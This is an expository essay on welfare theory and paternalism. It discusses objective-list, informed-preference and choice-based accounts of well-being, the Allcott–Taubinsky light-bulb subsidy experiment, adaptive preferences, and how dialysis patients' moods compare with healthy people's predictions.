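If a theory counts autonomy as one good among several, it gives limited protection against paternalism, because a large enough gain in the other goods can outweigh the loss of autonomy. Hurka thought that the value of autonomy might rule out forcing everyone into the single best activity but not the "milder illiberality of forbidding a certain worst activity". For firmer protection, a theorist has to hold that people have a right to make certain choices, even bad ones. Hedonists and preference theorists who want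 the same protection also have to accept such a right. The legal scholar Eyal Zamir argued that theories based on informed preferences can support paternalism too, since an official who takes away a man's cigarettes can claim to be giving him what he would want if he knew better.

Governments also promote some activities without forcing anyone to take part. They run schools and subsidize the arts. Raz thought they should spend taxes on public parks and not on free pornography. A theory of what is good for people bears directly on choices like these. It may also make officials bolder, since they can still wrongly infer that whatever is good for people should be enforced. Lewinsohn-Zamir acknowledged that an objective account encourages the state to be less neutral.

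Martha Nussbaum asked governments to secure capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be certain things, and to leave adults free not to use them. Her list of ten capabilities includes life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation with others, play and control over one's environment. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person who fasts has the opportunity to eat. Nussbaum did not want to measure people's situations by their satisfaction, partly because people who have been deprived may learn to want less. However, a list of opportunities is only an indirect measure of how well people's lives go, because two people with the same opportunities can use them very differently.

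### A use for the list in bankruptcy law

Lewinsohn-Zamir thought that lawmakers already rely on something like a list of objective goods. One of her main examples is personal bankruptcy in the United States, where federal and state laws let debtors keep particular kinds of property, commonly a home, a car, household goods and the tools of a trade. Most of these laws cap the value of each kind, although Florida and Texas had no cap for a home when she wrote. Debtors cannot sign this protection away to an unsecured lender in return for a cheaper loan.

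Protecting separate categories of a bankrupt person's property looks wasteful if the aim is to satisfy preferences. A bankrupt potter, for example, might rather lose her home and keep all of her kilns. Some scholars have proposed replacing the categories with a single sum of money and letting debtors decide what to keep. Others doubt that the protection should be compulsory, since people can usually decide how much insurance to buy.

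Lewinsohn-Zamir defended the categories by arguing that different goods require different property. People need shelter and clothing to live independently, books to learn from and tools to keep working. The value limits also make sense, because the important thing is an adequate home, and a mansion is more than that. California protected the money from the sale of a home for six months and from the sale of a car for ninety days, which gave debtors time to buy a more ordinary replacement. She thought the ban on waivers was justified because a debtor who signed everything away could end up destitute.

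Lewinsohn-Zamir's account fits these rules better than the economists' proposal does, but it isn't the only explanation. Legislators might ban waivers because people underestimate their chances of going bankrupt, a reason that an informed-preference theorist can accept. She replied that anyone who corrects preferences so heavily might as well admit to using an objective standard. Legislators might also worry that destitute debtors will have to live at public expense, a reason that doesn't depend on any theory of welfare. Homeowners can still mortgage the same home to a bank, which is surprising if the purpose is to ensure that they have somewhere to live. She answered that people seldom mortgage everything they own.

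A list of objective goods can also draw attention to things that people's preferences barely reflect. Kreitner's *Anti-preferences* uses the example of employment law. Workers have well-developed preferences about pay, benefits and time off, and economists can learn a lot from how workers trade these off against each other. They can learn much less from those trade-offs about what a whole system of wage labor does to people's lives, because no worker chooses the system when she accepts a job.

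### Weighing one good against another

Suppose that a town can afford either evening classes or a clinic. Its planners estimate that the classes would add 4 points of understanding and 1 point of health, and that the clinic would add 1 point of understanding and 3 points of health. A simple objective measure would be

gain in welfare = *a* × understanding + *b* × health

where *a* and *b* are the weights. If both weights are 1, the classes win by 5 to 4. If health counts double, the clinic wins by 7 to 6. Everyone involved may agree that health and understanding are good for people whether or not they want them, and the agreement will not help them to choose between 1 and 2.

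Lewinsohn-Zamir argued that governments would find objective measures easier to apply than preferences, because they can check whether people have schooling and shelter without finding out what each person wants. This does make the goods easier to measure, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give each one. Nussbaum avoided part of the problem by setting a minimum level for every capability and not allowing more of one to make up for a shortfall in another. But a town that cannot bring everyone up to the minimum still has to decide which shortfall to address first.

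The planners could choose the weights themselves, but it is hard to see why their tastes should matter more than the residents'. They could instead ask the residents. Health economists often do something similar when they ask people how many years of life they would give up to be free of an illness, and use the answers to score how bad the illness is. Those answers are stated preferences, so the planners would have an objective list of what to count, weighted by what people want.

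Objectivists have their own reasons to give preferences a limited role. Lewinsohn-Zamir held that the best mixture of goods varies from person to person, and that a person's own wishes are usually the best clue to hers. If autonomy is an objective good, choosing the mixture herself is also good for her. The grass counter can't make counting valuable by wanting to do it, but he can decide how to divide his time between mathematics and his friends.

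### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argued that economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare without holding that welfare consists in satisfying them. They argued that this requires only that people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, so welfare economics does not depend on any philosophical theory of well-being.

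Those conditions exclude a lot, including gifts towards a stranger's treatment and Ron's request for drug B. Kreitner pointed out that analysts can also go wrong earlier, when they infer preferences from choices, because people's choices depend on their beliefs about their options. He advised extreme caution wherever analysts cannot infer preferences from choices or welfare from preferences.

One might object that we cannot tell whether a preference is reliable evidence of someone's welfare without first deciding what welfare is. Kreitner describes a diner who orders chicken and gets steak by mistake. She enjoys the steak more than any meal in years, and is sure she would have enjoyed the chicken less. A hedonist will conclude that her order was a bad guide to her welfare. On a strict preference account, her order was a good guide, and the waiter's mistake made her worse off.

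We can often tell that a preference is misleading without first settling what welfare is. People could tell that a thermometer was broken long before they had a good theory of heat, because it disagreed with other thermometers and gave the wrong reading in boiling water. Similarly, we can tell that Ron's request was misleading because drug B would leave him ill, in pain and unable to do what he wants, and every theory of welfare counts at least one of these against the drug. So Hausman and McPherson need some beliefs about what is good for people, but not a complete theory of welfare.

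The evidential view does not settle the case of the grass counter. He is thinking only of himself and knows all the facts, so the answer depends on whether he is a good judge of his own interests, which is what preference theorists and objectivists disagree about. Kreitner suggested giving mental states, preferences and objective goods different weights in different settings, but choosing those weights takes the same kind of judgment. Most regulations do not raise the question in this form. An agency that asks people what they would pay to avoid a week of bronchitis has to check that they understand what bronchitis is like and are answering for themselves, but it does not have to decide how anyone should spend his life.

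## Correcting preferences for false beliefs and errors of reasoning

An agency asking people about bronchitis may find that many think it is a bad cold. It can use their answers anyway, or explain the illness and ask again. If it can't ask again, it can estimate what they would have answered if they had understood the question. By using that estimate, the agency overrides what people said, but it claims only that they would agree with the estimate if they knew more.

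Almost everyone accepts this kind of override in a case like Ron's. Robinson and Hammitt (2011), in *Behavioral Economics and the Conduct of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argued that benefit-cost analysis should generally reflect reasonably well-informed and thoughtful preferences. It is hard to say how much a person has to know, and how anyone else could find out what that person would then want.

### From true preferences to an ideal adviser

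Harsanyi, in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), distinguished a person's manifest preferences from his true ones. Manifest preferences are those his behavior shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. His true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thought a utilitarian should count only true preferences.

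Harsanyi believed that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. He also believed that people sometimes want things that are very bad for them. He reconciled these seemingly conflicting ideas by arguing that a preference is called bad for the person who has it when it conflicts with something they want at a deeper level, as Ron's request for drug B conflicts with his wish to get well. True preferences can still be cruel, since someone can know everything about his rival and want him to suffer. Harsanyi excluded such preferences separately, on moral grounds.

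The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more psychological test in 1979. He asked whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly brought the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. This requires more than knowing the facts. A smoker may know the death rates from lung cancer but never think of them when he reaches for a cigarette.

Both tests depend on what I would want for myself if I were better informed, and they can fail when the added information changes what I need. A lost tourist needs a map, but she would have no use for one if she knew every street in the city. Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed version of a person as an adviser. On his view, what is good for the tourist is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual, uninformed self to have. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction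 Theories of Welfare*, notes that even David Sobel, a leading critic of such theories, called this a step in the right direction.

### Whether the adviser is still the same person

Don Loeb objected that my fully informed counterpart would be so different from me that it is hard to see why his motives, even those concerning me, should matter to my good. If he knew from the inside what it is like to follow every career I could have followed and to love everyone I could have loved, he might find my actual life as dull as an adult finds a toddler's game. An adult who is fond of the toddler can still want her to have her game, but my counterpart is defined only as well informed, so he might not be fond of me.

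Connie Rosati doubted that an actual person would always recognize the judgments of their fully informed self as authoritative. This is a serious problem for a preference theorist, because the main attraction of the account was that a person's good should have some appeal to that person. If the informed self's advice doesn't appeal to them, the account has no advantage in this respect over a list of objective goods.

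Sobel doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. To compare a monk's life with a racing driver's, the adviser must know what each is like to live. The monk's experience may depend partly on never having known another life, and an adviser who remembers racing cannot have that experience. If the adviser forgets the racing in order to have it, he must later compare the two lives from memory, and neither will seem to him as it did when he was living it.

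If the facts the adviser knows include the truth about what is good for people, he will always give the right advice. But the theory then explains very little, because it amounts to the claim that the good life for a person is the one that somebody who knew what was good for her would want her to have.

All these objections depend on the adviser knowing everything. Ron needs to learn only one fact about two drugs, and learning it won't make him a different person.

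### How much a person has to know

Fumagalli accepts that the fully informed version of the theory is untenable and defends a more modest one. He holds that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, which he defines as those people are able to form from accurate information and careful judgment about their options. He requires some consistency but allows preferences to be partly uninformed and partly inconsistent. The amount of information a person needs can vary with the choice, from very little for choosing between orange juice and apple juice to a lot for choosing between two operations.

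The usual consistency requirement is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Suppose that a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any option for one he prefers. If he starts with A, he pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. He has spent $3 and has A again. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed them. That evidence helps him because it means people often accept the correction themselves.

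A more basic objection, made by the philosopher Richard Kraut and by Hausman and McPherson, is that something does not become good for a person just because she prefers it, however much she knows. Objectivists make the same complaint about the man who counts blades of grass. Fumagalli replies that most cases are less controversial than this one, and that every theory of welfare has disputed cases. This may reassure an economist who needs a standard that works most of the time, but it is not much of an answer to Kraut, because agreement about easy cases like Ron's does not settle why his recovery is good for him.

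The modest standard also requires someone to decide how much information is enough. Two analysts could set different requirements and reach different conclusions about the same person. Fumagalli admits that such decisions usually involve value judgments, which he attributes to the notion of welfare being partly evaluative. He is probably right, but this means that an analyst who corrects people's preferences is usually making value judgments as well as supplying facts.

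### A rule based on choices

Two economists tried to avoid guessing what anyone would want under better conditions. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed that one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. In the notation of Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, *x* is better than *y* if

*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every situation (*X*, *d*) in *G* whose menu *X* contains both *x* and *y*

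Here *C*(*X*, *d*) is what the person chooses from the menu *X*, and *d* is any feature of the situation that may affect her choice but has no bearing on how good the outcome is, such as the order in which a website lists the options or the time at which she has to decide. *G* is the set of situations that the analyst accepts as evidence about her welfare.

Suppose that Nadia's office provides lunch on Thursdays. When she has to order on Wednesday, she always chooses salad over cake. When she orders at the counter on Thursday, she always chooses cake. The rule gives a different result depending on which choices go into *G*:

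| Choices in *G* | Result |
|---|---|
| Wednesday's and Thursday's | Neither lunch is better for her |
| Wednesday's only | Salad is better for her |
| Thursday's only | Cake is better for her |

Some economists would discard Thursday's choice because temptation distorts it. Bernheim pointed out that one could as easily discard Wednesday's by arguing that people think about a pleasure too abstractly from a distance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. He thought neither argument was clearly better, and preferred to keep both choices and accept the ambiguity. Asking Nadia which choice she would rather live by wouldn't help, because she would have to answer at some particular time, and on Wednesday she would again be choosing from a distance.

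The rule is attractive because it never ranks options in a circle, provided that *G* includes choices from every finite menu, and never ranks another available option above one chosen in *G*. If Nadia takes the cake on Thursday and that choice is in *G*, no other lunch on the menu can rank as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel showed that theirs is the most discerning rule with this second property. But the same property means that a regulator who wants to improve on people's choices must first remove some of them from *G*. Removing choices can add rankings but never eliminates any, so the argument for an intervention depends on which choices the regulator removes.

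Bernheim would set aside choices in which the person got the facts wrong. He imagined someone who chooses *x* after hearing both options described, but *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been too dark to read in, we have good reason to ignore the choice of *y*. This evidence concerns only whether the person knew what he was choosing between, so we don't have to judge what he ought to want.

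He and Antonio Rangel applied the same idea to addiction. Drawing on neuroscience, they argued that repeated use of a drug damages the brain's system for predicting rewards from cues. When a user sees something he associates with the drug, the system gives a faulty forecast, so his choices in those moments are a poor guide to his welfare. His choices at other times, such as a decision to commit himself in advance, are a better guide. This case is much less clear than the dark room. The argument depends on the user being mistaken about how rewarding the drug will be. If he predicts that correctly and wants the drug very much, he has made no factual error, and by Bernheim's own standard his choice should stay in *G*.

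Bernheim defined what is better for people by what they choose, rather than using choices to discover what they really prefer, because he concluded that choices do not identify well-being without assumptions that nobody can test. Suppose a man shares a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty if he kept it. He might be happier still if somebody else gave him the whole prize, since he would then have the money without the guilt. But no choice of his could reveal this, because choosing to let somebody else do it would also make him feel guilty. Bernheim therefore offered his rule as a standard for policy, not a complete account of how well someone's life is going. He argued that unambiguous choices are probably a good sign of well-being, or that people should have what they choose anyway.

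### Why a tax should match the mistake

To set a tax or subsidy, a government has to express people's mistakes in money, as well as know which option is better. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) works out how to do this for a shopper choosing between an energy-efficient light bulb and an ordinary one.

Let *v* be how much more the efficient bulb is really worth to her, and let *b* be how much she undervalues it, perhaps because she forgets about electricity bills. She buys the efficient bulb if *v* − *b* is greater than *p*, the extra price she pays for it. If the bulb costs *c* more to produce and the government offers a subsidy of *s*, then *p* = *c* − *s*.

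Now suppose that the government raises the subsidy very slightly. The only shoppers who change their minds are those who thought that the efficient bulb was worth almost exactly *p* extra. If these shoppers undervalue it by *B* on average, it is really worth *p* + *B* to them, and it costs *c* extra to produce. The average gain from each switch is therefore

*p* + *B* − *c* = (*c* − *s*) + *B* − *c* = *B* − *s*

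If the bulb costs $2 extra to produce, the subsidy is $1 and the average mistake is $3, shoppers who switch think the bulb is worth $1 extra. It is really worth $4 extra, which is $2 more than the extra production cost, so each switch produces a gain of $2. Raising the subsidy keeps producing gains until *s* equals *B*, so the best subsidy equals the average mistake among people on the point of switching, which Allcott and Taubinsky call the average marginal bias. The same reasoning applies to a tax on something people overvalue. It closely resembles the standard argument that a pollution tax should equal the harm an extra unit of pollution does to others.

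The formula is the same whether shoppers are misinformed, forgetful or bad at arithmetic, but the direction of their mistakes matters. If marginal shoppers' mistakes about the value of the efficient bulb average out to zero at every price, the best subsidy is zero even though nearly everyone is wrong. The average also hides losses, since a subsidy may lead a shopper who makes no mistake to switch to a bulb that is worth less to her than it cost to produce.

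### An experiment with light bulbs

American efficiency standards enacted in 2007 banned traditional incandescent bulbs. The government estimated that the standards would save consumers between $27 billion and $64 billion over thirty years, and valued the reduction in carbon emissions at no more than $16 billion. Most of the estimated benefit therefore came from savings that consumers could already have had by buying different bulbs. Perhaps they did not know about the savings, or perhaps they knew but disliked compact fluorescent bulbs, then the main alternative.

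Allcott and Taubinsky ran an online experiment with 1,533 people from a panel that recruits Americans from randomly selected addresses. Each participant received $10 to spend on either one compact fluorescent bulb or a package of four incandescents. Both typically sold for about $4. Most participants made fifteen choices between them at different prices, read two screens of information, and made fifteen more. The researchers then picked one of the thirty choices at random, charged the participant for it and shipped the bulbs, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

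The treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with compact fluorescents, including electricity. They had to type in the difference, and 89 per cent eventually typed the correct answer, $40. Some of them also read that compact fluorescents contain mercury and take time to warm up. The control group read about the number of bulbs in American buildings and sales trends, which the researchers expected to have no effect.

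| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Average extra amount people would pay for the compact fluorescent before the information | $2.90 |
| Average increase caused by the information | $2.30 |
| Share choosing the compact fluorescent at equal prices, control group | about 65% |
| Share choosing it at equal prices, treatment group | about 77% |

From these results the researchers estimated that the best subsidy was about $3, slightly more than many electric utilities were offering. They also estimated that a ban would do more harm than good if its only purpose was to correct ignorance and inattention. Nearly a quarter of the informed group still chose incandescents when the prices were equal, and many would have paid much more for them. A ban would harm these people more than it would help all those who had been mistaken.

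Earlier researchers usually measured mistakes by comparing how information and price cuts affected sales. In this experiment, at prices just below equality, the information changed as many choices as a $0.94 discount. But people who were close to switching at those prices raised their valuation by an average of $2.11. The two measures can differ because the most mistaken shoppers may not be the ones who respond to a small subsidy. If everyone who undervalues the efficient bulb prefers the other one by at least $2, a $1 subsidy corrects none of their mistakes, though good information might correct them all.

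The $3 figure is accurate only if the information removed people's mistakes and did nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky describe this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. A screen that compares $56 with $16 might make people give running costs more weight than they would on reflection, which would make the estimate too high. If people kept other mistakes that the screen did not address, the estimate could be too low. They also had to assign a value to people who preferred the same bulb at every price. They used $15, which gives an average effect of $2.30. Using $12 lowers the effect to $1.98, and using $20 raises it to $2.83. Their conclusion about the ban held under most, but not all, of the alternative assumptions they tried.

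In a second experiment, conducted in the stores of a large home improvement retailer, information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought. Shoppers there could already read about energy costs on the shelves and packages, and they had more to distract them. The result suggests that the mistake was smaller in real stores than online, which would justify a smaller subsidy and further weaken the case for a ban.

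In terms of Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the online study sets aside the first fifteen choices and keeps the last fifteen, because many people had apparently overlooked a fact about electricity bills. This makes the case closer to the dark room than to addiction.

### Whether there are informed preferences to find

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that many of these corrections are based on the idea that every person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychological errors prevent this agent from getting what it wants. On this view, economists could find out what the person really prefers if they could remove the errors. Infante and his colleagues see no general reason to believe that such an agent exists.

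Nadia's lunches make their doubt plausible. Even if we tell her exactly how many calories are in the cake, how it will taste and how she will feel at three o'clock, she may keep choosing salad on Wednesdays and cake on Thursdays. She would have no false belief left to correct, and no rule of logic determines how much she should care about cake. If we insist that she has one real preference underneath, we are assuming something we have not observed.

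If a person's informed preference is treated as hypothetical, as only what she would want under better conditions, it still needs some connection to her actual welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that a self with a radically different brain would be a different individual, who could not judge the original person's welfare. Mario Rizzo made a related point in 2025, calling the relation between hypothetical preferences and an actual person's welfare tenuous.

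Fumagalli replies that economists can say when a preference is informed without assuming any agent inside the person. They need only check whether the preference rests on accurate information and is reasonably consistent, whatever psychological process produced it. He points out that Bernheim thinks people often weigh the different aspects of an experience only when they have to choose. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not require an underlying consistent preference, because it allows that neither option may be better.

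This is a good defense of the rule, though it means the rule gives no answer in Nadia's case. It defends the $3 subsidy less well, because the subsidy formula needs a definite value of *v* for each shopper. For light bulbs, *v* could be what she offered to pay after reading the screen, which was an actual choice. But the researchers could have written an equally accurate screen that presented savings of $40 over eight years as about 42 cents a month, and this might have impressed shoppers much less. If two accurate descriptions lead the same shopper to different valuations, the size of the subsidy depends on which description the researchers happened to choose.

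Fumagalli suggests, following Bernheim, that economists can report a range in such cases, from the lowest to the highest amount people would pay under different descriptions. A range is often enough for a decision. If every accurate screen implied a best subsidy between $1 and $4, the government could safely offer $1, even though nobody could say whether it should offer more.

### Whether officials could know them

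Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that even if people have informed preferences, officials cannot find out what those preferences are. In one of their examples, a man plans to save a tenth of his income but spends it instead. An official could conclude that he is too impatient when he spends, that he is too strict when he plans, or that he should save some amount in between. Each conclusion would make his preferences consistent, but the official cannot tell which one the man would endorse.

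A familiar point is that people usually know their own affairs best. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) traces it to Mill, who thought society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, or right in general but wrong about the particular person. Friedrich Hayek later made our ignorance of what other people know the main argument for liberty.

Fumagalli thinks that Rizzo and Whitman exaggerate the difficulty. People's choices are rarely so inconsistent that they provide no guidance, and economists can often work from the consistent ones. They can also ask factual questions to check whether someone understood a choice, or track her eyes to see whether she looked at each option. Fumagalli has a less convincing reply to the claim that only the person herself can decide how much to value the present against the future. He says that this claim presupposes that welfare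 depends entirely on a person's own attitudes, and that theories of this kind face serious objections. Many of those objections come from people who believe in objective goods, and they could be turned against his own account.

The light bulb experiment gives a better answer to part of the argument. Officials can set a subsidy if they know the demand for the bulbs and the average mistake among people close to switching. An experiment can estimate both, so officials don't have to know what any particular shopper wants. Unlike a ban, the subsidy also leaves people free to buy incandescents if they have their own reasons for preferring them. But this answer works because the mistake is about an electricity bill. An official can correct the arithmetic of the man who fails to save by showing him how compound interest works. If he still spends the money, the official has no bill to check to find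 out whether he is making a mistake or is just impatient.

According to Sunstein, Bernheim's later work tries to protect people's authority over their own lives by separating direct judgments, about what they want for its own sake, from indirect judgments, about how to get it. Evidence of human error may then give no reason to doubt direct judgments. Sunstein is sympathetic, and thinks officials should normally respect adequately informed and sufficiently unbiased choices that affect only the chooser. But he thinks regulators almost always have to deal with indirect judgments. One of his examples is a car buyer who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. She doesn't want the camera for its own sake, so her decision depends on how much she predicts it will help her, and the regulator may know more about that than she does. If most consumer choices are like this, most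 are open to correction in principle, and it matters a great deal who has the power to correct them.

Sunstein also holds that officials may sometimes override a choice that passes both tests, if it will cause people to die early or become seriously ill and what they get in return is not nearly enough on any plausible account of welfare. He urges great caution, because reasonable people care about different things. An official who prevents such a choice is relying on a judgment about what is good for the person. She is not correcting his preference, since he would choose the same thing again with all the facts in front of him.

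## Preferences shaped by deprivation

People who have had very little for a long time sometimes stop wanting more. They may understand their situation well, so giving them more information would not change what they say they want. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when having few or bad options has shaped it. Many think that governments should not take such preferences at face value, but they disagree about why.

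### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster took his main example from a fable. A hungry fox can't reach the ripe grapes on a high vine and decides that they are too sour to eat. Elster pointed out that for a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them. It would be strange to use that preference to justify keeping the grapes from him.

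The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and one taste would correct him. In a harder version, he knows they are sweet but no longer wants them. He has no false belief to correct, and if only his present desires matter, going without grapes does him no harm unless he is still hungry.

Elster thought people could adjust to their limits and remain autonomous, provided they changed their own desires on purpose. A runner with a ruined knee, for example, might take up swimming and work at learning to enjoy it. Elster called this character planning, and contrasted it with the fox, whose desires change without his noticing. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, notes two further differences that Elster saw. Unplanned adaptation tends to go further than it needs to, and it usually works by lowering people's opinion of what they can't have, whereas the runner can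 learn to like swimming without telling herself that running was boring.

### Jayamma and the brick kiln

The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. He thought that people in lasting poverty learn to take pleasure in small comforts and to want only what they have some chance of getting. One of his examples came from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Widows were an especially deprived group, and Sen thought they reported less illness because they had learned not to see their condition as something to complain about.

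Martha Nussbaum described a woman called Jayamma, who carried bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala, in south India, for about forty-five years. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work, and only men could move up to better-paid jobs. Jayamma did not protest. According to Nussbaum, she didn't even waste energy getting upset, because she thought nothing would change. Nussbaum had cases like hers in mind when she preferred capabilities to satisfaction.

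Jayamma may not have had an adaptive preference. She preferred working at the kiln to having no income, which was sensible given her options, but nothing in the story suggests that she preferred low pay to equal pay. Her expectations had adapted, and perhaps also her sense of what was worth complaining about. An official who took her silence to mean that she was happy with her wages might be attributing to her a preference she never had. If she had instead come to believe that women should earn less and had opposed an equal-pay law, the official would need a reason to override something she really wanted.

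### How the preference arose

Elster looked for the reason in the preference's history, but it has proved hard to say what makes a history bad. If the fox's desire is suspect because it changed unconsciously, then so are most desires, since, as Colburn points out, hardly anyone consciously decides to become hungry or sleepy.

On another view, a desire is a person's own if it agrees with what she wants to want. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. By this test, her desire not to wash the dishes isn't her own, yet Friedman thought her resistance might well be more autonomous than her wish to obey.

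Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they depend on covert influence, meaning that they have an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he realized he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. The runner knows exactly why she took up swimming, so her preference doesn't undermine her autonomy in this way.

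This test separates the fox from the runner, but it is less reliable for judging whether satisfying a preference is good for someone. A man may fall in love with his wife partly because another woman turned him down, and never realize it. The marriage may still be very good for him. A prisoner serving a life sentence, by contrast, might deliberately train himself to want nothing outside his cell. He passes the test because nothing about the change is hidden from him, but his contentment is poor evidence that he is living well.

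### Whether it survives better options

One could instead give people better options and see what they choose. Elster suggested that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity can't explain why she wants to do it. This test is attractive because it leaves the answer to the person concerned. If the kiln offered Jayamma training for a better job and she took it, we could tell what she preferred without a theory of welfare.

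She might also refuse. After forty-five years, she might feel too old to learn, or fear what her neighbors would say. She would have kept her preference even when offered a better option, but perhaps only because she had adapted so thoroughly. We could not conclude that being excluded from the job in her twenties had done her no harm.

The test can also wrongly classify a sound preference as distorted. Suppose a man spends contented evenings playing cards with his neighbors until a casino opens nearby, and within a year he prefers the slot machines. His old preference did not survive wider options, so it fails the test, although most people would say the new one is worse for him.

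### Whether its object is bad

Some philosophers add a condition about what the person has come to want. Serene Khader holds that a preference calls for a response when it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that do not support flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. Her first condition explains why we worry about someone who has stopped wanting enough to eat but not about the happily married man.

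A test based only on what a person prefers misses people who have adapted to something good. Suppose a girl who loves mathematics hears throughout her schooling that it isn't for girls. She loses interest and becomes a contented nurse. Nursing is worth wanting, so her preference passes the test, even though prejudice turned her away from a career she might have loved.

In 2017, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that adaptation itself does not explain why some adapted preferences are poor guides to a person's welfare. People constantly adjust their preferences to what they can have, usually without harm. When an adapted preference is a poor guide, the reason might instead be that the person is misinformed, that the preference conflicts with what she really values, or that its object is bad for anyone. Any of these faults would matter just as much in someone who had always had plenty of options.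 For example, if going hungry is bad for a poor woman who no longer minds it, it is also bad for a rich woman who doesn't care about food.

Dorsey's argument is persuasive about welfare, but a preference's history can still be useful evidence. If someone has never had an alternative, we have reason to ask whether she knows what she is missing. The history may also matter for justice. The girl who became a nurse has a complaint against her school even if her life has gone as well as it would have in mathematics.

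If the objection is to what a person prefers, outsiders have to judge which things are bad for people, and they can be confidently wrong. Elizabeth Barnes makes this point about disability. Many disabled people say their lives are good, and some say they wouldn't want to lose their disability. Other people often explain this away as adaptation. Barnes accepts that adaptive preferences exist, but she objects that this explanation assumes disability is bad for people, which these disabled people deny. People in a society hostile to gay people could have dismissed their happiness in the same way, and the more gay people said they were glad to be gay, the more widespread they would have thought the adaptation was.

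### When adapting is good for the person

Satisfying an adapted preference may now be best for a person, even if she adapted to something worse than she could have had. Rosa Terlazzo argued that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone when judged from an earlier point in her life and good for her when judged from a later one, and that this holds on all the main theories of welfare.

For example, a girl of twelve might stay at school and become a teacher, or leave to marry young and run a household. She leaves, and by fifty she is devoted to the household and has no interest in teaching. Staying at school may have been much better for her at twelve, but giving up the household for a classroom at fifty could take away most of what she enjoys and wants. An objectivist might agree, since her closest relationships and greatest accomplishments are now in the life she has. If so, it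 can be wrong to push the woman out of her home even when it is right to keep her granddaughter in school.

### The moods of dialysis patients

Researchers can check how well people adapt to illness by comparing patients with healthy people. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 49 people with kidney failure. Most patients with this condition spend about three hours on dialysis three times a week and must restrict what they eat and drink. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education.

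Everyone carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random times, in most cases once in every ninety minutes. At each beep, they rated how they had been feeling just before it, from very unpleasant (−2) to very pleasant (2). Afterwards, the healthy participants estimated what their moods would be if they were on dialysis, and the patients estimated what theirs would be if they had never had kidney disease.

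| Mood | Average |
|---|---:|
| Patients, as recorded | 0.70 |
| Healthy people, as recorded | 0.83 |
| Healthy people, imagining life on dialysis | −0.38 |
| Patients, imagining they had never been ill | 1.16 |

The recorded moods did not differ statistically significantly, and the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23. Healthy people expected to feel bad on average as patients, while the patients felt fairly good. The patients also seem to have underestimated how far they had adapted, since they thought good health would have made them much happier than the healthy participants were.

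Only 35 per cent of the patients approached agreed to take part, and happier patients might have been more willing. But patients who declined gave their typical mood an average of 0.74 on the same scale. Illness might also lower people's standards, so that a patient calls "very pleasant" what a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a test of this with diabetes and emphysema, in which patients and healthy people also rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff and an unpleasant boss. The patients used the scale in much the same way as everyone else, but ranked their own illness as less bad, relative to the other items, than healthy people did.

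An average can still hide a lot of misery. In *Understanding the impact of haemodialysis on UK National Health Service patients’ well‐being*, Jones, Harvey and colleagues (2017) note that depression is particularly common among people with end-stage kidney disease. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* followed 156 patients for a week and found that many had worse moods and more fatigue after dialysis sessions. Riis and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that healthy people's predictions are too gloomy than that kidney failure has no effect on mood.

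### Whose valuation health policy should use

Loewenstein and Ubel explain that when Britain decided which new drugs to pay for, it scored illnesses by what members of the public would give up to be rid of them. If the public wrongly expects dialysis to make people miserable, the error can affect what the health service buys.

Using patients' answers would not always favor spending more on patients. Riis and colleagues cite a study from 1978 in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Suppose that a health service treats 0 as death and 1 as full health, and multiplies the rating by the number of years:

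| Benefit over ten years | Patients' rating | Healthy people's rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeping someone alive on dialysis | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Restoring full health to someone who would otherwise live on dialysis | 4.4 | 6.1 |

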